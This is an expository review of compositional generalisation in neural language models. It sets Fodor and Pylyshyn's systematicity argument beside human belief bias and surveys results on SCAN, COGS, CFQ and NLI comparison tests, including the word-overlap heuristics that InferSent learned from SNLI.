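# Do neural language models generalise compositionally? Parallels with human reasoning errors and what they imply for evaluation

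## What compositional generalisation and belief bias are

A learner generalises compositionally when it correctly handles a new combination of parts and rules that it has met in training, but never together. For example, an English speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the dog is awake" without having heard it before. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can do the same and, if so, whether they do it for the same reason. Belief bias, a term from the psychology of reasoning, is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, regardless of whether the arguments are valid. The two subjects developed in separate literatures, but both concern rules that should apply to any content but that learners apply more reliably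 to some content than to other content.

### Language, representation and behaviour

Compositionality can be a property of at least three different things, and some of the disagreement in this field comes from sliding between them.

In its oldest use, compositionality is a property of a language. On the standard formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality*, the meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into the meaning of the subject, the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into the meaning of the predicate, and those two meanings then combine. Idioms are the familiar exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean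 does not help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

Representations other than sentences can also be compositional. For example, the arrow and the red circle on a road sign appear on many other signs and mean roughly the same thing on each. Thoughts and the internal states of a network are the cases that matter here. A representation of "Anne saw Bob" is compositional if it has parts for Anne, Bob and seeing, and the same parts can be rearranged to form the representation of "Bob saw Anne".

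Behaviour is compositional when a system gives correct answers on new combinations. Systematicity is the closely related property that anyone who can process one combination of parts can also process its structural variants. Most tests measure behaviour, because a tester can score answers without knowing what goes on inside the system. Inferring representation from behaviour is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who hears "the dog is awake" for the first time may draw on the meanings of whole sentences they already understand, and not only on the meanings of the words.

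### What a sequence model learns

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit sums the activity that reaches it and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The weights determine how strongly one unit affects the next, and they store what the network has learned. A sequence model is a network that takes in items in order, usually words, and produces either another sequence or a single label.

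Neural language models are trained on examples, without a hand-written grammar. For each example, the network produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process is repeated over a very large number of examples. A large language model is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in ordinary text. It turns each fragment into a long list of numbers, combines these lists into further lists, and ends with a probability for every possible next fragment.

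How well a model appears to generalise depends on the test. Test examples are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and resemble it statistically, as a random sample withheld from training would. They are out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the training data, for example because the sentences are longer or a word appears in a position it never occupied in training. Experimenters can create such a difference with a held-out split, in which they reserve chosen combinations only for testing.

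A high in-distribution score is compatible with the network having learned quite different things. Natural language inference (NLI) makes this easy to see. In this task the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, built test pairs out of comparisons, starting from premises such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". There are at least two ways to deal with this premise:

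- An abstract rule is a rule stated over variables. One such rule is that "X is more Y than Z" contradicts "Z is more Y than X", whatever X, Y and Z are. Another is that any sentence entails itself.
- A surface heuristic is a shortcut keyed to some feature that tends to go with the right answer. For instance: if the hypothesis contains the same words as the premise, answer "entailment".

If the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, the rule and the heuristic both correctly give entailment. If the hypothesis is instead "The man is more cheerful than the woman", the rule correctly gives contradiction, but the heuristic still gives entailment because the words are the same. A method that looks only at which words occur cannot tell these two hypotheses apart, so it can score at most 50% on a balanced set of such pairs. In ordinary training data, where pairs of the second kind may be rare,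 the same method could do well enough that nobody would notice the flaw.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The claim that networks lack something needed for rules of this kind is much older than current language models. Its best-known statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network. They defended what they called the Classical view, that the mind works more like a computer program, storing structured symbolic expressions and operating on them according to their structure.

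Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise is that thought is systematic. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised an enormous phrase book might be able to say one and not the other, since any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thoughts must come in related groups as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the premise to animals, betting that any animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse. They also extended it to inference, so that anyone who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will conclude the same from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store".

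Starting from systematicity was a careful choice, because the argument then assumes much less than an older one that started from productivity, the supposed capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. A connectionist could reject the older argument by denying that any finite creature has that capacity.

The second premise is that a classical symbol system guarantees systematicity. If the thought that John loves the girl is built from parts for John, loving and the girl, using a rule that accepts any two noun phrases and a suitable verb, then a system that can build that thought has what it needs to build the thought that the girl loves John. The parts must also keep their meanings across contexts, or the two thoughts would not be related in content.

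The third premise is that nothing in a connectionist network as such does this job. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat the nodes of a network as atomic. A node labelled "P and Q" does not contain a node for P, so a network that can infer P from "P and Q and R" may be unable to infer it from "P and Q". It is just as easy to build a network that handles only one of these inferences as one that handles both. A connectionist could stipulate that all biological networks happen to handle both. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this leaves out the mechanism that makes them do so, and that the only known candidate is a classical architecture.

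The connectionist has two options. If the network implements a symbol system, as a chip implements a program, then connectionism is a theory of the implementation and the classical theory remains true of the mind. If the network implements no such system, the systematicity of thought goes unexplained. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) derives from the second option the prediction that networks should fall short of human performance on tasks that demand compositional generalisation. Behavioural experiments can test this prediction, but they cannot so easily settle the rest of the argument, because a network that passed every test might have done so by implementing a symbol system. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise reads Fodor and Pylyshyn's compositionality as a property of representations.

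### Replies, and where opinion stands

Paul Smolensky was an early opponent of Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were already answering his work in 1988. In his view, a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" extracted from "can with coffee" differs from the one extracted from "man with coffee", and such patterns share only a family resemblance.

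Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This works because "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. If the two relations were merely similar, we would need to specify what kind of similarity is enough. Requiring both to be transitive isn't enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris. This seems right as an objection to a loose notion of resemblance. It is less clear that it works against a network whose patterns are similar enough that it gets the inference right nearly every time, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's own principle requires only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs.

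Other critics thought that the argument proved too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports David Chalmers's point from 1993 that the argument, if it worked, would rule out systematicity in every network, including those that implement a classical system. Since the brain is a network, human thought could not be systematic either. Several philosophers added that classical systems do not guarantee systematicity by themselves. A programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". This weakens the second premise to the claim that systematicity comes more naturally to a system built on symbols, and it is hard to say how much that should count against networks.

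Another reply is that human systematicity is itself partial. Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that careful attempts to define systematicity end in either trivialities or falsehoods. Someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" does not obviously understand "within a watch" and "without an hour". If people have such gaps, then having gaps does not by itself make a network unlike a person, and one has to compare where the gaps occur in each.

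Robert Hadley made the challenge easier to test by distinguishing grades of systematicity. At the weakest grade, a network recognises "Mary loves John" as a sentence even though that exact string was not in its training data. Strong systematicity requires it to do so even if "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. Strong semantical systematicity requires it to interpret the sentence correctly as well. Networks reached the weakest grade early on, but claims that they have reached the other two have been disputed.

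Researchers still disagree, partly about the evidence and partly about what would count as an answer. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claim that a network can match human systematicity after meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the network gets better at learning new ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined Lake and Baroni's model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution. They regard the 1988 challenge as unmet, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

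Large language models produce and process new sentences fluently, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers are still investigating whether the models have anything like a compositional semantics. If they do not, systematic behaviour is weaker evidence for compositional structure in people than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. A defender of their argument could answer that these models train on far more sentences than any human hears, and so may reach the same behaviour in a way that a child could not.

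### Validity and belief

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, which relate categories to one another by words such as "all", "some" and "no". An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For a syllogism this depends only on its form. Here is an example:

> No reptiles lay eggs.
> All crocodiles are reptiles.
> Therefore, no crocodiles lay eggs.

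The argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, even though the first premise and the conclusion are in fact false. A person who calls it invalid because crocodiles do lay eggs is showing belief bias. Psychologists call an item like this incongruent, because logic and belief favour different answers. Replacing "lay eggs" with "have fur" makes the item congruent. The form is the same, but the conclusion is now believable, so someone who ignores the logic will still answer correctly. Belief bias is one kind of content effect, which is any change in people's answers caused by changing what a problem is about while keeping its logical form the same.

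Judging by believability thus works much like the word-matching heuristic in the comparison pairs. It agrees with the rule on many items, and only an item where the two give different answers will reveal it. Dasgupta and colleagues drew this parallel themselves. Their network could learn abstract rules and apply them in new contexts under certain circumstances, and they compared its shortcomings in doing this to belief bias.

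In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn expected inferences of the same logical type to generally call on the same capacities, but people treat the egg and fur versions of one syllogism differently. Their explanation of sentences that are grammatical but very hard to follow, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", suggests an answer. They attributed the difficulty to limited memory and attention, and held that the speaker's knowledge of the language was intact. Belief bias may be similar, since it is especially noticeable in adults under time pressure or mental load. But if a person can have a rule and still misapply it when reasoning about crocodiles, then a network's failure on some contents does not show that it has no rule. The narrower question, for both people and networks, is what determines where a partly learned rule fails.

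## Tests on held-out combinations and how sequence models scored

To find out where a partly learned rule fails, an experimenter needs to know exactly which examples the learner has seen. That is impossible with a person and difficult with a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The main benchmarks in this field therefore use small artificial languages or controlled fragments of English. The experimenter writes a grammar, generates all the examples from it, and divides them into a training set and a held-out test set.

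### SCAN: translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around left after jump twice" works out as follows:

- "After" reverses the order, so the second half of the command comes first.
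- "Jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP.
- "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

The correct answer is therefore JUMP JUMP followed by four rounds of LTURN JUMP, and a network gets credit only if its whole output sequence matches. Someone who knows that "x twice" means doing x and then doing it again can apply this to any x, including a verb they learned a minute ago.

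Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. An encoder network read the command, and a decoder network turned the final summary into actions. The researchers tried 180 configurations on each of four ways of splitting the data. The accuracies below are for the best configuration on each split, averaged over five training runs.

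| Split | What the network trains on | What the test contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands, chosen at random | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and all commands for other actions | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands for other actions | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

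The random split is easier than it looks. One network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, and about 54% after training on 2%. But even in the 2% version, the training set contained every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, an average of eight times each. A network could therefore do well by remembering the halves and joining them.

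On the length split, networks failed partly because they ended their answers too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented the best network from doing this, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. It still did much worse on longer answers, scoring about 96% on commands that need 24 actions but 23% on those that need 48.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result, because the two splits pose the same logical task. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the training data. The network had seen the action LTURN in many contexts, since commands such as "walk left" also produce it, but it had seen JUMP only as the translation of the single word "jump". Its internal representations fit this account, as they did not group "jump" with the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means that the representations of two commands point in the same direction, "run" scored 0.73 with its nearest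 neighbour, "look", while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

This test may ask too much. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no problem with the "jump" split, but conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of these, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The network learned the pattern gradually, whereas a learner with a rule over variables would not need 32 examples of the same verb.

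Networks with high scores could also fail in odd ways. In a typical run on the "turn left" split, the network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another action to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". A person seems unlikely to show this pattern of errors.

Lake and Baroni also ran a small English-to-French translation test outside SCAN. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with a made-up French equivalent, to the training data. Of eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", the network translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

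Baroni also co-wrote *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which responds to this work by arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. SCAN also covers very little of English grammar.

### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses language closer to ordinary English than SCAN does. The network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event in which x₁ smiles. As in SCAN, only an exact match counts as correct.

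The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject, and the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 types of gap, and Kim and Linzen divide these types into two groups.

Lexical generalisation requires using a familiar word in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. The hedgehog sentence is an example, because the training data contain many other nouns in object position. Structural generalisation requires building a new sentence structure. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two structural cases involve deeper nesting. The training sentences contain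 up to 2 levels of embedding, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and the test sentences contain 3 to 12.

Kim and Linzen tested a Transformer and two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that help them retain information. A Transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, processes all the words in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each word matters to each of the others. All three models scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences that involved no gaps. The table averages their results on the cases with gaps.

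| Network | 18 lexical cases | 3 structural cases | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 41% | 0% | 35% |
| LSTM reading forwards | 37% | under 1% | 32% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 19% | 0% | 16% |

Scores on individual lexical tests varied widely around the averages. The Transformer scored 99% when it had to use a verb in the passive after seeing it only in the active. It scored between 0% and 17% when it had to use a noun in a sentence after seeing it only as an isolated word, a test that closely resembles SCAN's "jump" problem. Scores also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

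More examples helped the Transformer with words but not with structures. When Kim and Linzen gave it 100 sentences for each held-out word instead of one, its overall score rose from 35% to 63%, but it still scored zero on all three structural cases. Making the Transformer about five times larger did not help.

Kim and Linzen think it is fair to expect a network to handle 12 levels of embedding, even though people struggle with far fewer. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they attribute the human difficulty to limited memory, which the networks do not share. The question of fairness matters less because the networks also failed at depths of 3 to 5, which people can manage.

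The test with modified subjects is more debatable. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 declarative sentences with modified subjects and over 100 with modified objects. Children therefore hear a few examples of the structure, and whether people could generalise to it without any has not yet been tested.

### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

SCAN and COGS rely on the experimenter's intuition about which combinations to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced this intuition with a measurement. They generated the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. For each question, the network must write the query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts.

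Keysers and colleagues call the basic elements of an example its atoms and the ways of combining them its compounds. Suppose the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test uses the same atoms in different compounds. In the actual dataset, the atoms are the grammatical and other rules that generated the question, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together.

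A good test should keep the atoms as similar as possible between training and test, and make the compounds as different as possible. Otherwise a network might fail simply because some word was rare in training. To measure similarity, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training data, qₖ is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all items. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no items. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats training and test data symmetrically. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs there.

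A toy language with only two commands, "walk after run" and "run after walk", shows the effect. Both commands contain the same three words, so if we count words as atoms, the atom divergence is 0 however we split the data. Let the first command make up 90% of the training data and 10% of the test data, and the second make up the rest. Then:

C₀.₁ = 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

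The compound divergence is only about 0.15, even though the proportions are reversed. Now remove "run after walk" from training altogether:

C₀.₁ = 1^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.126 + 0 = 0.126

The divergence jumps to about 0.87. With α set to 0.5, the same two splits would have had divergences of 0.40 and 0.68, so the smaller α makes the divergence depend much more on that last step from rare to absent.

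For the real data, an algorithm starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds examples to each in turn. At each step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it can also remove examples. The resulting maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits of CFQ have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of around 0.7. Splitting CFQ by answer length gives a compound divergence of only 0.18 and a slightly higher atom divergence than the MCD splits.

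Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a variant called the Universal Transformer. On a random split of CFQ, all three scored above 97%. On the MCD splits they scored 14.9%, 17.9% and 18.9% respectively, despite training on about 96,000 examples. On MCD splits built for SCAN, they scored 6.1%, 1.1% and 1.2%. In the one CFQ split analysed for errors, the most common error was leaving something out. For example, given the question "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands in for a name, the best system left out "female".

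They also built splits with intermediate levels of divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Differences in compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. This is quite strong evidence that the main source of difficulty was new combinations rather than longer sentences.

However, an MCD split is hard to interpret because, as Kim and Linzen point out, the training and test sets need not differ in any way that a linguist would recognise. A score of 18% on CFQ shows that a network copes badly with new combinations in general, but not which generalisation it failed to make, as a score of 0% on modified subjects in COGS does.

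### Five separate abilities

A single accuracy figure may also combine several abilities that come apart. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, distinguish five, drawing on the linguistic and philosophical literature. One is systematicity, and the other four are as follows:

- Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in the training data.
- Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged.
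- Localism means working out the meaning of each smaller part before using it in the whole. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) gives the same result if we replace (2 + 3) with 5.
- Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule even to its exceptions, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". Hupkes and colleagues count it as evidence that the learner has a rule to apply.

To test these, they built an artificial task of nested instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "Append swap F G H , repeat I J" swaps the outer letters of F G H to give H G F, repeats I J to give I J I J, and then joins the results into H G F I J I J. They trained an LSTM network, a Transformer, and a convolutional network, which builds its representation from small windows of neighbouring words.

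| Test | How it works | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | New examples of the same kind as in training | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Four pairs of adjacent instructions, such as "swap repeat", never appear in training | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Test sequences are longer than training sequences | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, synonyms common | An invented synonym appears as widely as the original | 80% | 95% | 98% |
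| Substitutivity, synonyms rare | The synonym appears only in very short sequences | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | The network's answer to the whole should match its answer when forced to do the parts first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Training includes exceptions, and the score shows how far the network applies the rule to them | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism scores measure how often two answers agree, and the rest are accuracies. The overgeneralisation score measures accuracy against the rule, so a high score means the network often gave the regular answer where the training data had an irregular one.

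The Transformer's localism score is the surprising result. The model handled synonyms as equivalent almost every time and showed a strong tendency to apply rules, yet its answer to a whole instruction matched its own step-by-step answer only about half the time. It had evidently learned some procedure other than the inside-outwards one that the task's definition suggests, and that procedure was right on 92% of ordinary examples. Hupkes and colleagues had designed the task so that high accuracy should require systematic recombination, and were surprised by how far the systematicity scores fell below the accuracy scores.

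They also warned against reading the results as general claims about the three architectures. They had taken their training settings from earlier work on comparable data without searching for better ones, and different settings might have changed the results.

### What overturned the early failures

*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, showed that fairly simple changes to training and to the encoding of word positions improve systematic generalisation in Transformers. A Transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so it needs a signal that marks where each word is. If that signal is an absolute position, a network trained on sequences of up to 22 items has not been trained on position 30. Using the distance between words instead helps because short distances, such as three, occur in both the training sequences and longer ones. Some of the early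 failures therefore reflected seemingly minor technical choices and were not evidence about what neural networks can learn in principle.

Other researchers changed the architecture or the training procedure. Kim and Linzen reported that by 2020 one specially designed network had solved all of SCAN's tests with isolated verbs, including "jump", but that progress on the length split remained minimal. Meta-learning later also raised scores on SCAN and COGS.

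Standard architectures also differ from one another. *Success and failure of compositional generalisation in distributional models of language* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of models that learn about words from the contexts in which they appear. The researchers trained several types of model on an artificial language in which the acceptable combinations depended on more than one word at a time, then tested them on new sequences. Transformers generalised to the new combinations, as did graphical models, which represent words as nodes in a network, but recurrent networks and models based on word co-occurrence counts did not. The researchers suggest that, to generalise in this way, a model needs to represent a word both individually and as part of the phrases in which it occurs.

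This seems plausible, and it fits the results of Hupkes and colleagues, where the Transformer did much better than the LSTM. It fits the other benchmarks less well. The Transformer and the forward-reading LSTM scored almost the same on COGS, and the LSTM did slightly better on the MCD version of SCAN, although both did terribly there. An architecture that can represent the right structure may not learn to use it from a given set of examples.

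Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of ordinary text before any training on the benchmark, made a larger difference. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two pretrained models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, further on the benchmarks. In one condition, the models learned to imitate the correct answers. In the others, they then also had reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight candidate answers to each question and training shifted it towards the ones that scored better than the rest. The table compares their best results with the best from the early networks, which were trained from scratch.

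| Test | Best early network | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 20.8% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 35% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 18.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |

Imitation alone gave between 78% and 83% on both COGS and CFQ, so most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. These models are also vastly larger than the early networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* that a model may also have encountered some of the supposedly new combinations during pretraining. Even so, scores this high rule out any claim that neural networks cannot do these tasks.

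An overall COGS score in the low eighties is compatible with complete failure on new structures, because a model that solved all 18 lexical cases and none of the three structural ones would score 18 out of 21, or 86%. Fu and Liu list 3,000 test sentences for COGS, while Kim and Linzen's generalisation set has 21,000, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. SLOG, a successor to COGS, concentrates on structural generalisation and is therefore a better benchmark for measuring progress on new structures.

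Two of the SCAN results suggest that progress has not been steady. Both pretrained models did worse on "turn left" than a small recurrent network did in 2017. Part of the reason may be that Lake and Baroni reported the best of 180 configurations, but the gap is large. On the length split, scores hardly improved in nine years.

Reinforcement learning did help with length, raising Llama's score from 11.9% to 23.4%, but apparently by making the model choose better among answers it could already produce. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per command and counted the command as solved if any answer was right, the model trained only by imitation reached 23.8% and the best reinforcement-trained version reached 24.4%. On CFQ and on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, they also found that the wrong answers of imitation-trained models contained more fragments common in the training data, because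 the models were reusing familiar sequences when given unfamiliar combinations.

Least-to-most prompting handles length differently, and it did succeed on SCAN, where early models had failed. The prompt gives a pretrained model a few worked examples that break a long command into shorter ones. The model then translates the shorter commands and builds on the results. For "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", it might translate "jump around left", use the result to translate "jump around left twice", then do the same for the second half and join the two. No single step is much longer than the examples, and the model's weights do not change. However, the person writing the prompt has shown the model where to split the command, which is a substantial part of what SCAN was meant to test.

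### Asking for the rule itself

Xu and colleagues show a model the whole dataset, rather than holding out combinations, and ask it to write a program that generates the outputs from the inputs. Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 possible strings. Each output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter determines four of the cells independently of the other letters.

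The score depends on how compactly the program captures this. An ideal program needs eight entries, each linking one letter to its four cells, for a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists all the examples needs 16 entries, each with four letters and 16 cells, for a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong output adds 20 to the size. Xu and colleagues convert the result to a scale on which 100 means a fully compositional program and 0 means one no better than a list.

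They tested 11 models released by early 2025, including several reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer. One of these, o3-mini, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 when it controlled a two-by-two block, 27.3 when it controlled a column, and 0.7 when it controlled four cells scattered at random. All four versions had the same logical structure, and o3-mini's programs rarely gave a wrong output in any of them. In the scattered version, it almost always resorted to listing the examples.

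GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, failed in the opposite way. Its programs for the row version were nearly as compact as the ideal, but they gave the wrong output for almost all of the 16 strings. On an ordinary test with held-out combinations, a model that memorised a list and a model that invented a false rule could both score close to zero.

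## How training data teach a network heuristics in place of rules

A test can show which shortcut a network learned in place of a rule if each likely shortcut produces a different pattern of errors. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues built the comparison pairs described earlier as such a test in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). Four of the five extended the work in 2019.

### The same words in a different order

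The network they tested, InferSent, was then among the best at representing whole sentences. For each word, it looks up a list of 300 numbers that an earlier system derived from which words appear near each other in ordinary text. It reads these lists in order and produces a single list of 4,096 numbers for the sentence. It processes the premise and the hypothesis separately, and a small classifier then uses both results to choose entailment, contradiction or neutral. Since the lists for individual words already contain a good deal of information about meaning, InferSent mostly had to learn how words relate within a sentence.

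InferSent was trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. Crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. InferSent scored 84.84% on SNLI's own test pairs.

The new test, Comparisons, has three types of sentence pairs, with 14,670 pairs of each type. Its vocabulary is close to SNLI's, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure. The table shows the hypotheses paired with the premise "X is more Y than Z", and how InferSent and a simpler baseline scored.

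| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis | Averaged-word baseline | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X | 50.00% | 50.37% |
| More-less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z | 48.98% | 45.24% |

In each row, the two hypotheses differ only in word order, so a model that ignores order cannot score above 50%.

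The baseline averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which discards their order. A network can beat such a baseline without using the relations between words, though researchers often took any higher score as proof that it used them. InferSent beat the baseline by 20 points on the more-less items, but so would a program that answered "contradiction" every time.

The baseline scored 30.24%, well below 50%, because it can also answer "neutral", which is never correct here. It gives both hypotheses the same label, so its score is half the share of items that it labels entailment or contradiction. It therefore answered "neutral" about 40% of the time. Averaging also blurs which words a sentence contains, so a network can beat the baseline just by keeping better track of them.

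### Three heuristics and their source in SNLI

InferSent's errors followed a pattern. It labelled almost all the "same" items as entailments and almost all the more-less items as contradictions, and it leaned towards contradiction on the "not" items. Dasgupta and colleagues inferred three heuristics from this, and then checked whether each would have worked on SNLI:

- **Overlap:** if the two sentences share most of their words, don't answer "contradiction". Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions, compared with 33.3% in the whole dataset. Workers who had to contradict a caption often just described a different scene. One caption has people trying to climb a ladder in a tree, and the contradicting hypothesis has people watching a ball game.
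- **Antonyms:** if a word in one sentence is the opposite of a word in the other, answer "contradiction". Of the SNLI pairs with such words, 61.2% are contradictions and 18.0% are entailments.
- **Negation:** if only one of the sentences contains a negation, answer "contradiction". Of the SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", 58.4% are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments.

Dasgupta and colleagues interpret these heuristics through the theory of ecological rationality, which Herbert Simon and others developed to explain human shortcuts. A simple strategy can do almost as well as a general one if it exploits regularities in the learner's environment. InferSent's environment was SNLI, and training does little to replace a shortcut that rarely causes errors there.

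The statistics fit some of the errors better than others. Of the 1,000 pairs with the highest overlap, 50.8% are entailments and 40.7% are neutral. High overlap is therefore good evidence against "contradiction" but weaker evidence for "entailment", which InferSent predicted.

The antonym heuristic is less reliable for sentence pairs with high word overlap, and Comparisons pairs share nearly all their words. In the high-overlap SNLI pairs, only 28.9% of those with antonyms are contradictions, while 34.3% are entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this subset as the top 10,000 pairs, but by Bayes' rule the published figures fit the label proportions of the top 1,000. If the subset is the top 1,000, antonyms more than triple the chance of a contradiction, from 8.5% to 28.9%, but contradiction is still not the most likely label. InferSent may have learned the heuristic from SNLI as a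 whole and applied it where it works less well. Negation remains a strong cue in the high-overlap pairs, where 60.0% of pairs with a negation are contradictions and 7.5% are entailments.

InferSent was somewhat sensitive to word order. The 2018 paper reports that, on the "not" items, it applied the label "entailment" more often to contradictions than to entailments. The contradictory hypothesis, "X is not more Y than Z", keeps X and Z in their original places, while the entailed one swaps them. InferSent may therefore have treated a change of order as evidence against entailment, which is right for the "same" items but wrong for these. This would help explain why it scored below 50%, though Dasgupta and colleagues offer it only as a suggestion.

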